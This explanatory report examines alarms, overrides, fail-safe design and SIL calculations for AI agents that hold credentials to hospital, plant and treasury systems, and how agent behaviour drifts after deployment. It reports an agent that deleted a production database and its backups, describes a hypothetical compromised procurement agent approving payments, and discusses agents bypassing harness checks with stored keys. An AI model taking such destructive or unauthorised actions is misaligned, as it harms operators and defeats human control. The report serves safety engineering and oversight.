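# Alarms, human override and fail-safe requirements for AI agents with access to clinical, industrial and financial systems

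## What an AI agent with credentials is, and what alarms, overrides and fail-safes do

An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software that runs it, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems. An agent asked to deal with an unpaid invoice may look it up, match it to a delivery note and pay it, whereas a chatbot would only return text. The agent needs a credential to do this, meaning a password, key or token that lets it use an account or service.

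Some of those accounts control critical systems, meaning clinical, industrial and financial systems whose wrong operation can injure people or cause large losses. ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and partner agencies from four other countries report in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure. Dangerous machinery has long had protections. Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893 (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026), and alarms, emergency stops and automatic cut-outs are now common. Most of these protections guard a fixed device, whose maker sets its function before sale and changes it only through a controlled update. Whether they can also guard against an agent depends first on how an agent acts.

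### From a model's output to a changed system

The model in an AI agent produces output but does not execute anything. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop, with the developer's application executing the code. That application is part of the harness, the conventional software around the model that holds its credentials and turns its output into actions.

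For example, when an agent pays a company's suppliers, the harness sends the model the day's invoices and a list of available operations, including "release payment", which has fields for payee, account and amount. The model returns a request with the fields filled in, but no money has moved yet. The harness checks that the request is correctly formatted, attaches the company's banking credential and sends the instruction to the bank. The bank's computer, which doesn't receive the model's reasoning, checks the credential and moves the money. The harness then passes the bank's reply to the model, which produces its next request.

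Zhu and Cai (2026) write in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." They represent the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the person or institution that delegates authority. The notation separates a model's capability from its authority to act, because the credentials a model holds need not match how well it reasons.

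Only the harness turns a request into an action, and the bank accepts only a valid credential, so these are the two places where people can block an action whatever the model outputs. At the harness, a developer can sort operations into those allowed automatically, those requiring approval and those prohibited, as in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) adds narrowing, in which an external monitor compares the request with what the user granted and allows only a more limited version. The bank can issue a token that allows reading balances but not making payments, or one that allows payments only to listed suppliers up to a ceiling, and these limits hold even when the harness has a bug.

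Telling a model not to do something is weaker than a control that works whether or not the model complies. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) argues that instructions alone make enforcement probabilistic, because it then depends on the model's compliance. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision" and places the model outside the trusted part of the system, along with fetched web pages and files written by strangers.

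All this assumes that every action passes through the harness, a condition called complete mediation, which *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) lists among its design principles. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer may find a stored key there and open its own connection, bypassing any checks on the payment tool. Organisations also issue credentials that allow far too much access. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a model may do well on a benchmark while its harness grants access too broadly. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups, as IT Brew reported in *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* The company's chief executive blamed blanket permission to run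 deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

Even with a sound harness and a narrow credential, an AI agent can make harmful mistakes. A hospital agent needs permission to change doses, and the same permission lets it set a wrong dose. A rule on maximum doses would catch the largest errors but miss the rest. People need other safeguards for those, which machine safety calls alarms, overrides and fail-safes.

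### The vocabulary of machine safety

An *alarm* is a signal, such as a smoke detector's beep, that a condition needs a person's response within a known time. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator, lists what an alarm needs before a hazardous plant can count it as protection: a sensor, something that announces the condition, a person's response, and equipment through which the response takes effect. A smoke detector in an empty house has only the first two, because nobody is there to respond.

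The known time comes from the *process safety time*, the interval between a dangerous fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. Suppose a washing machine's inlet valve sticks open and water reaches the floor six minutes later. The process safety time is six minutes, and a louder alarm does not lengthen it. Everything has to fit inside:

detecting + noticing + deciding + acting + the machine's own lag < process safety time

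*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) gives the usual rule of thumb for automatic protection, which is to finish in under half the available time. Dearden treats the half as a judgement about prudent margin. For the washing machine, that means three minutes. Someone who needs a minute to notice the alarm, a minute to get downstairs and half a minute to close the tap would just meet the limit, but someone in the garden would take too long. Definitions differ slightly on when the available time ends. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* measures it to the hazardous event, while the version that Analog Devices quotes in *The Importance of Time* measures it to the moment by which protective action must be complete. Akintoye and Harrow complain in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* that designers too often neglect both this interval and the operator's expected response time.

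A *protective layer* is a safeguard that works independently of the thing it guards against. A pressure cooker's relief valve is an example, because it opens at a set pressure whatever the hob is doing. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industries, IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003), also uses a relief valve as an example, and its definition covers things like the size of a vessel or an emergency plan as well. Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. If one lump of food can block both the cooker's regulator and its relief valve, the two count as a single layer.

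Engineers rate a layer by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed. A valve that sticks once in a hundred demands has a probability of 0.01, so it cuts the number of bursts by a factor of 1/0.01, or 100. HSE allows a factor of up to 10 for an alarm with a human response, as a low-integrity function. Anyone who claims more must treat the whole arrangement, including the person, as a safety instrumented system under a stricter standard.

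An *override* is a person's power to block, change, take over or stop what a system is doing. The red button beside an escalator is the simplest kind, since anyone may press it and no expertise is necessary. It can still fail. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button; he died ten days later. An unnecessary press can also hurt people, because a sudden halt may throw riders off balance. (Plant engineers often use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for temporarily disabling a safety function, as The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* records. Here it always means the person's power over the system.)

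A *fail-safe* design leaves the system in a safe state when something fails. In many gas cookers, the flame heats a small sensor, which produces a current that holds the gas valve open against a spring. If the flame goes out or the sensor breaks, the current stops and the spring closes the valve. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary (AIChE, 2024) describes a fail-safe as counteracting an *anticipated* source of failure. That condition is awkward for agents, because an agent can send a well-formed, properly authorised but mistaken order without any component breaking, so nothing triggers the fail-safe.

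A *safe state* is a condition in which the controlled process causes no unacceptable harm and people can keep it there. Analog Devices notes that for a spinning motor this is usually standstill, unless the motor is keeping an aircraft in the air. More generally, the IEC notes that some safe states exist only while something continuously controls the process. A state can also be safe in one respect and worse in another, according to the definition in IADC's *Safe State*. For example, an electric lock that opens when the power fails lets people escape a fire but also lets burglars in.

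### Three agents, and how fast they can do harm

From here on, this report uses three invented agents as examples. The entry each agent makes in the computer is worth separating from its effects, because people can nearly always reverse the entry but may not be able to reverse the effects.

The hospital agent reads patient records, creates and cancels medication orders, and changes the drug, dose or timing. If it orders the wrong tablet for the next morning's round, staff have overnight to find the mistake, but an urgent intravenous dose may reach the patient within minutes. Omissions take longer to cause harm and are harder to notice. If the agent wrongly cancels a blood thinner, nobody will see a problem until a clot forms, perhaps days later. Staff can restore the order in seconds but cannot take back a drug the patient has received, although some drugs have an antidote.

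The plant agent writes temperature settings into a factory's control system, which then drives heaters and valves to reach them. A large vessel may warm so slowly that an operator has an hour to respond, but other equipment leaves almost no time. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a simulation in which a steam line loses its cooling spray water and the temperature climbs rapidly. The automatic protection, with an estimated response time of 15 to 60 seconds, has to act before the pipe wall reaches 280°C. An operator watching a screen could not be relied on to react that quickly. One command restores the old setting, but the metal takes time to cool and any cracks in the pipe remain.

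The treasury agent releases payments. A batch file may wait until the bank's cut-off time, whereas an instant payment reaches the payee in seconds. The company can cancel a payment before release, but after settlement it needs the cooperation of the recipient or the recipient's bank, and a fraudster is unlikely to cooperate. A financial loss, unlike a death, can be made good by insurance or a later refund, but an agent can repeat an error across a list of four hundred suppliers before anyone opens the report. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a similar case, a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. In their example, an attacker compromises a minor tool attached to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments without triggering alerts. The logs look legitimate because they record every action under a trusted identity.

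### Why the rules depend on behaviour that stays the same

Rules for fixed devices are based on the expectation that a device will keep behaving as it did in testing. IEC defines verification as demonstrating that, for specific inputs, the outputs meet the requirements in all respects. Its account of failure relies on a similar regularity. Hardware wears out at unpredictable times but at predictable rates, which engineers can quantify. Failures caused by mistakes in design or software, which IEC calls systematic failures, are hard to quantify this way, but each has a definite cause. The failure recurs whenever that cause is recreated, until the design is corrected.

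An agent's actions are harder to predict from its input. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that prompts that look identical may lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the text it has in view, or changing data from outside. A passed test therefore shows only that the agent acted correctly on that occasion. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a benchmark of service tasks, where a system that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable when it has to succeed on every repeat. Their formula also implies that a test result applies only to the exact combination in S that was tested, so a new model version, an added tool or a change in the hospital's records system creates a combination that nobody has tested.

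Conventional software also fails in ways its makers don't expect, and IEC concedes that they cannot predict its failures statistically. But an engineer who finds a bug in an infusion pump can reproduce it, fix it and run the test again. An agent may well give the right answer the next time it gets the same input, and then nobody can be sure whether the fault is gone.

In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, with the security agencies NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for "control incidents". The term covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the controls its operator has imposed. The agencies' examples include unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators and unauthorised financial transactions, which is roughly what the plant and treasury agents could do. The definition excludes actions induced by an attacker. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*,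 in National Law Review, summarises the practices.

### The Five Eyes position

The broadest official statement so far is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and five other agencies published on 1 May 2026. The agencies are from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They advise that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains.

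That reverses the reasoning for a fixed device, which is tested first and trusted as a result. ASD's ACSC and its partners still want testing, but they ask organisations to plan for problems that testing misses. They recommend defaults that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and mechanisms for rolling back to known-good behaviour. Organisations should classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval where an error would have serious consequences. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

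The same agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. None of the three example agents has a low-risk task. But the guidance also prescribes human approval and short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, so the agencies apparently expect some operators to use agents for them. The guidance is best read as advice to start with low-risk work and meet certain conditions before going further. Its scenarios are hypothetical and it gives no incident rates, so it supports a cautious assumption but doesn't show how often agents go wrong. Later guidance from the same five countries, reported in ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*, adds that operators of critical infrastructure should keep manual fallbacks ready in case their AI becomes unavailable.

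## How safety requirements are set for fixed devices

Makers of fixed devices estimate how often a machine would hurt someone if it had no protection, and they decide how often is tolerable. The protection has to reduce the rate of harm to that tolerable level. Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, a risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Industrial plants follow IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, or a version for their own industry. HSE's *Functional safety* lists several of these versions, including IEC 61511 for the process industries.

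### From intended use to tolerable risk

Both methods begin with what the device is for. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer describes the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes use errors such as a tired nurse's slip. CEN (2026), the European standards committee, goes through the standard clause by clause in a draft guide to machine learning in medical devices. It notes that a manufacturer can restrict the intended use if the device performs differently for some groups of patients. For a plant, engineers start from the process design, the layout and the staffing.

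The engineers then list the hazards, both in normal operation and when something has broken. IEC requires the analysis to consider start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and to include human error among the causes. They must also record their assumptions, such as how often equipment fails and how much they rely on people to step in. Once the plant is running, its operators have to compare how often the protection is called on with how often the engineers assumed it would be.

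In ISO 14971, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. When nobody can estimate the probability, which CEN notes can happen with machine learning, the manufacturer should judge the risk on severity alone. This rule would be demanding for the hospital agent, because a manufacturer that can't estimate how often the agent will order a fatal dose can't argue that fatal doses will be rare.

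Neither standard sets a tolerable level of risk. ISO 14971 leaves the criteria to the manufacturer's top management, although the device's benefits must outweigh the remaining risk. For industrial plants, the tolerable level depends partly on national law. IEC mentions a principle common to many countries, under which a company keeps adding protection until the cost is out of proportion to the risk it removes. A target such as "no more than once in 1,000 years" is therefore a policy choice that another company or country might make differently.

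### A clinical case: automated insulin delivery

Some people with diabetes wear a device that gives them insulin automatically. A sensor measures glucose, a model predicts how the level will change based on factors such as meals and planned exercise, and another component calculates the dose. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical regulators, uses this as its example of a therapeutic device. Engineers call this arrangement physiological closed-loop control because the device measures the body, treats it and measures again without waiting for a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued technical guidance on closed-loop control in medical devices.

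If the sensor reads too high, the device gives insulin the patient doesn't need, and their blood sugar may fall to a dangerous level. ISO 14971 sets an order of priority for dealing with such hazards. The manufacturer first looks for a safer design, such as a fixed limit on how much insulin the pump can deliver in an hour. Protective measures come next, such as an alarm or a way for the wearer to intervene. Instructions and training come last, and CEN puts the plan for handing control back to the user in this group.

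The manufacturer must then verify both that each measure is in place and that it works. For a device like this one, IMDRF suggests that evaluators may assess both the model's predictions and whether patients do better.

The insulin device makes its own decisions all day, but its output is always an amount of one drug. A tester can find the largest dose it can give and check what happens at that dose. The hospital agent can order any drug in the pharmacy for any patient and can also cancel orders, so its list of hazards would include nearly everything that can go wrong with prescribing.

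Its manufacturer would also have less guidance. ISO (2026) published the final version of the machine-learning guide in June, and it excludes devices that use generative AI or large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind most agents. If the hospital agent counts as a medical device, ISO 14971 still applies, so the manufacturer has the same duties as any other but has to work out how to apply the standard to machine learning without the guide.

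### Layers and safety integrity levels

Once plant engineers have decided how much risk to remove, they divide that reduction among protective layers. IEC prefers an inherently safe process, such as one that can't get hot enough to burst its vessel. Where that isn't practical, engineers add mechanical protection like relief valves, or a safety instrumented system. HSE describes such a system as sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, plus valves or other equipment that bring the plant to a safe state.

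When layers of protection are independent, their failure probabilities multiply. If a relief valve fails on one demand in 100, and an unconnected automatic cut-out fails on one in 10, both should fail on only one demand in 1,000. This calculation is wrong if a single cause can disable both layers, so IEC requires an assessment of shared causes before anyone relies on it.

IEC grades each safety instrumented function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. The level depends on the average probability of failure on demand for a function that acts only occasionally, and on dangerous failures per hour for one that works continuously.

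| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The IEC advises companies to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because it is hard to achieve and harder to maintain over the life of a plant. If the analysis shows that SIL 4 is needed, engineers should consider changing the process or adding more layers of protection.

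A low enough probability of failure does not by itself qualify a safety function for a safety integrity level (SIL). Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the sensors and valves of a SIL 2 function must normally keep working after one dangerous fault, which usually means installing two of each. The standard relaxes this requirement for hardware with a record of prior use, provided that users can adjust only settings such as the measuring range and that a password or jumper protects those settings.

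### A worked calculation

Imagine a heated vessel whose temperature runs dangerously high once in two years. The company will tolerate a burst no more than once in 1,000 years, and the only protective layer is an automatic cut-out. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the target as

PFDavg = h / d

where PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, h is the tolerable rate of harm and d is the rate of demands. Here h is 0.001 a year and d is 0.5 a year. The cut-out may therefore fail on at most 0.002 of demands, or one in 500, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

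A cut-out does nothing most of the time, so it can be broken for months before anyone notices. Engineers find such faults with a proof test, which makes the device do its job on purpose. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses this approximation for a single device:

PFDavg = λT / 2

λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay undetected until a test, and T is the time between tests. The 2 comes from averaging. Just after a successful test, the chance that the cut-out is broken is close to zero. It then climbs almost in a straight line to λT just before the next test, so the average is half of that. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also describe the average as the fraction of the test interval during which the function is down.

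Suppose λ is 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 57 years. That sounds very reliable, but with yearly testing (T = 8,760 hours) the result is

2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00876

This is more than four times the limit, and the vessel would burst about once in 228 years. The figure still lies within the SIL 2 band, so a SIL 2 label on the cut-out wouldn't have revealed the problem. Testing every 2,000 hours, or roughly every twelve weeks, gives

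2×10⁻⁶ × 2,000 / 2 = 0.002

which just passes. There is no margin, however, and the approximation leaves out repairs. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the fuller single-channel formula, PFD = (λDU + λDD) × tCE. It includes failures that the equipment detects by itself (λDD) as well as those it does not (λDU), and tCE is the average time the channel is out of action. If a repair takes eight hours and the vessel stays in use meanwhile, undetected failures alone bring the result to 0.002016, slightly over the limit. A careful engineer would test more often or buy a better cut-out.

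The approximation also holds only when demands are rare. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that a test usually finds a fault before an emergency occurs. With tests every 2,000 hours, the product is about 0.11. With yearly tests it is 0.5, which is not far below 1 and is another reason to doubt the yearly schedule.

Frequent tests don't help with faults that the test can't find. HSE gives the example, with made-up figures, of a safety valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year. The plant shuts down for a full test only every four years, so the average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months catches a sticking valve or a faulty solenoid, which account for 0.009 failures a year. The faults that cause the other 0.007 are still found only at the full test. The average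 drops to about 0.015, and even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014. An agent's developers face a similar limit if they keep testing the same familiar tasks, because they learn nothing about the tasks they left out.

### How little an ordinary control system may claim

A plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. It is separate from the safety system, and the IEC limits how much engineers may rely on it.

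The first limit concerns how often the control system itself causes danger. Unless the system meets the safety standard, engineers may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. In the table above, SIL 1 begins just below that rate. If a company claims a lower rate, HSE classes the control system as a safety system. The *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, says the sentence setting this limit is perhaps the most argued-over in the standard.

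The second limit applies when engineers count the control system as a protective layer. They may then claim that it reduces risk by a factor of less than 10, again unless it meets the full standard. IEC notes that part of the same control system may have started the problem. According to Kenexis, the later edition keeps this limit and also restricts how many times engineers can count control-system layers in one accident scenario. Kenexis adds that a backup controller on hot standby, ready to take over, does not count as redundancy.

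The plant agent writes temperature settings, so it is in the control role. IEC's reasoning provides no basis for giving it more credit than the conventional software it works alongside, and it should probably get less. Once in 11 years is the lowest failure rate that engineers may assume for an ordinary control system, and they still need grounds for assuming it.

An unreliable agent also raises the standard for everything around it. Suppose it writes a dangerous setting once a month instead of once in two years. HSE treats more than one demand a year as high demand, for which a device is measured by its dangerous failures per hour. The limit of one burst in 1,000 years is about 1.1×10⁻⁷ an hour, and the cut-out from the worked example fails nearly 18 times as often, at 2×10⁻⁶ an hour. Testing it every twelve weeks is no longer enough, because the agent will usually write another dangerous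 setting before the next test. The company would need a much better cut-out for the same vessel.

This all assumes that the agent can't interfere with the cut-out. Under IEC's test of independence, neither broken parts nor programming access to ordinary functions must be able to cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. If the plant agent's credential also lets it raise the temperature at which the cut-out acts, the cut-out fails that test.

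### Controlling changes

The calculation applies to the plant as the engineers assessed it. To keep it valid, IEC requires companies to document, review and approve any change to the safety system other than replacing a part with an identical one. Companies must also be able to identify every component, including software, and keep unauthorised ones out of service. Before the hazard is first present, a team with at least one senior person from outside the project must assess the whole arrangement. IEC advises considering another assessment after a modification.

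This works well when changes are discrete, such as fitting a new valve. AI software may need frequent updates to keep performing well, and a full reassessment each time could delay useful fixes. Regulators' answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer sets out which changes it expects to make, the limits on them and how it will check each one. If the regulator approves the plan, the changes it covers need no full reassessment. The FDA already authorises such plans. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, supports them but has not yet written them into its regulations.

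Deciding what belongs in the plan is difficult. In February 2026 the MHRA discussed this with clinicians, manufacturers and other specialists as part of the AI Airlock, its programme for trying out rules on real AI medical devices. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports the delegates' views, which are not the regulator's policy. One case they discussed was NHS Safe Summarisation, an LLM tool that summarises patient records for clinicians. Its developer can change the underlying model, the rules that control how the tool uses it, the information the model receives or the settings it runs with, and a change to any of these can affect the others.

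Delegates thought a plan could often cover small refinements to the prompt (the written instructions given to the model) if the developer documented them and performance stayed within agreed limits. They considered a new version of the underlying model riskier and, in most cases, outside the plan. Giving the model additional trusted documents might improve the tool but would probably still need a structured evaluation.

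For the hospital agent, that would put one of the most likely changes outside the plan, because AI companies regularly release new models and retire old ones. The delegates were unsure how to handle changes to an underlying model that the device's manufacturer can't clearly see. They also felt that a change nobody can adequately monitor should not be eligible for a plan.

Small changes are a separate problem because they accumulate. Twenty trivial prompt edits might together produce a different device. The delegates agreed that manufacturers should track the combined effect, but not on when a product becomes a new one. They also thought that giving clinicians less of a role in checking was more likely to count as a significant change, even if the software's accuracy stayed the same.

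Checking each change is harder with an LLM than with ordinary software. Engineers usually run a regression test, repeating old inputs after a change to see whether the output differs. Because an LLM's output varies anyway, the change may not have caused the difference. A second AI model could grade the first one's work, but delegates warned that it might miss the same errors. The test set may also need updating. Eye2Gene, another of the workshop's cases, helps identify inherited eye diseases, and each gene its developers add makes a fixed set of test cases less representative. If they update the set, they lose the reference point they used for earlier versions.

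A device can also go beyond its intended use without a planned change. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* contrasts traditional devices, whose purpose changes only when the manufacturer deliberately changes it, with LLM products that may show abilities nobody validated. TORTUS, for example, transcribes consultations and drafts clinical notes. Its makers register it in the lowest risk class, but it would probably need a higher one if it began to influence diagnosis. Delegates felt that a disclaimer was not enough, and that what the product does should decide whether it counts as a medical device.

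In a draft dated 7 April 2026, IMDRF addresses the same problem across the life of a device, from planning to retirement. It advises manufacturers who build on another company's general-purpose model to check the model's version history, how often it changes and how long the supplier will support it. It also advises them to log which version produced each output and to be able to return to an earlier one. IMDRF warns that an unchanged model can perform worse over time if patients or clinical practice change. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and IMDRF acknowledges that generative and autonomous systems may need more than the draft offers.

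### What the method takes for granted

The method depends on the device having a bounded function, because people can list its hazards only if they can list its actions. The cut-out either closes a valve or doesn't. The treasury agent has few kinds of action, but it can combine any payee with any amount and any account it can access, and the same payment may be legitimate one day and fraudulent the next. Limiting the agent's credential to listed suppliers and a maximum payment would give the analyst something closer to a finite list of actions.

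The analyst also has to know how the device fails. HSE notes that IEC 61508 sets stricter requirements for parts whose behaviour is not well defined, such as programmable systems. A stuck valve has symptoms that a proof test can check for, but when an agent misreads an invoice, its output may look identical to a correct payment. CEN asks manufacturers to include such silent failures in the overall risk.

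Finally, λ has to stay roughly constant, or last year's failures are of little use for predicting next year's. An agent has no natural equivalent of λ. How often it errs depends on what people ask it to do, so a rate measured on routine invoices may not hold at the end of the financial year. The rate is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 500 demands, testers need about 1,500 representative demands without a failure. If the supplier then replaces the model, they have to start again.

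## Why an agent's behaviour changes after deployment

An agent's behaviour can change because its operator or AI provider changes something, or because it is given tasks unlike any it has handled before. Even identical requests can produce different actions, so an agent's error rate is less steady than a valve's failure rate (λ).

### Identical requests, different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible token is, and the software then draws one at random, favouring the more probable ones. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should always get the same answer.

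A model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, the setting that should in theory make its output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, gave 80 different answers when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

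The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions, and their order can depend on how many customers' requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. The hospital agent's answer could therefore depend on how many other requests the provider's server is handling.

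Thinking Machines wrote code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the load, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The code is slower. On a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that normally took 26.

Both birthplaces are correct, but in an agent the token in doubt might be a digit in a dose or the name of a tool. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how often agents succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant with web access. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and they used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found free of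 errors. Their score for consistency is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and only 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five.

Consistency was low for every model. Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The newest models broke rules less often. Across all models, the most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for anyone running the treasury agent. The study used one harness for each benchmark and no clinical or industrial tasks, so its scores don't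 apply directly to the three example agents.

Performance may also depend on the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one physics problem to a date-stamped version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, 6,930 times in total. The average score was 0.632 out of 1 and showed no trend over the three months, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, with a swing of about 0.14 from lowest to highest. They suspect that providers save computing power when servers are busy, perhaps by sending some requests to a compressed copy of the model, but they couldn't check this from outside. Because they used only one problem, they also couldn't say how large the swing would be for other work.

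### Changes at the provider

New model versions are the most familiar change. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares successive generations of openly available chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Across 40 comparisons, scores changed by 8 percentage points on average, and nearly half of the changes were declines.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its average accuracy stays the same. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports a test in which Google's Gemini classified 12 mathematics tasks before and after an update from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. It classified seven tasks correctly each time, but the two sets of seven differed. A hospital that compared only total scores could miss that its agent now mishandled a drug it used to handle correctly.

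Operators don't always learn of an update, because some model names are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

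An agent's behaviour can also change because of faults in the servers that run its model, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. On 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for much longer inputs. Only 0.8% of requests were misrouted at first, but a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and could remove the most probable token from consideration. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

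A small test could easily have missed the misrouting in its early weeks, when 0.8% of requests were going astray. A customer who sent 100 independent requests would have had about a 45% chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) of never reaching a faulty server. Anthropic also missed the problem in its own evaluations, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so a few customers were affected far more than average. For customers who used the same model through Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18%. The company denies ever lowering quality because of demand or time of day, so its servers should not produce the rhythms that Tschisgale and Wulff attribute to load.

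Outsiders have begun checking for such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities the provider reports for the most likely tokens. A lasting shift in the average probabilities means that something has changed. Running the test hourly costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve their models) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them.

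Their method can't distinguish a new model from a new chip, and it needs output probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large gateway reported. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model noticeably shifts the answers, then sends those inputs repeatedly. The hospital could use either method to detect a change in its agent's model, but not to tell whether the agent had become more dangerous.

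### Changes the operator makes

Operators edit an agent's instructions, tools and permissions, often for reasons unrelated to safety, and even a single edit can affect its performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes one such edit to Claude Code, a programming agent for which Anthropic develops both the model and the harness. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company removed the instruction four days after adding it.

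In March it had also lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this a month later after complaints. Neither change altered the model itself. A hospital that writes its own prompts can make the same mistakes, and one that buys a finished agent depends on its supplier to test even small prompt changes, such as an added sentence about brevity.

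Some of these edits are not honest attempts at improvement. Three times in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on altered instructions while serving users on the social network X. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

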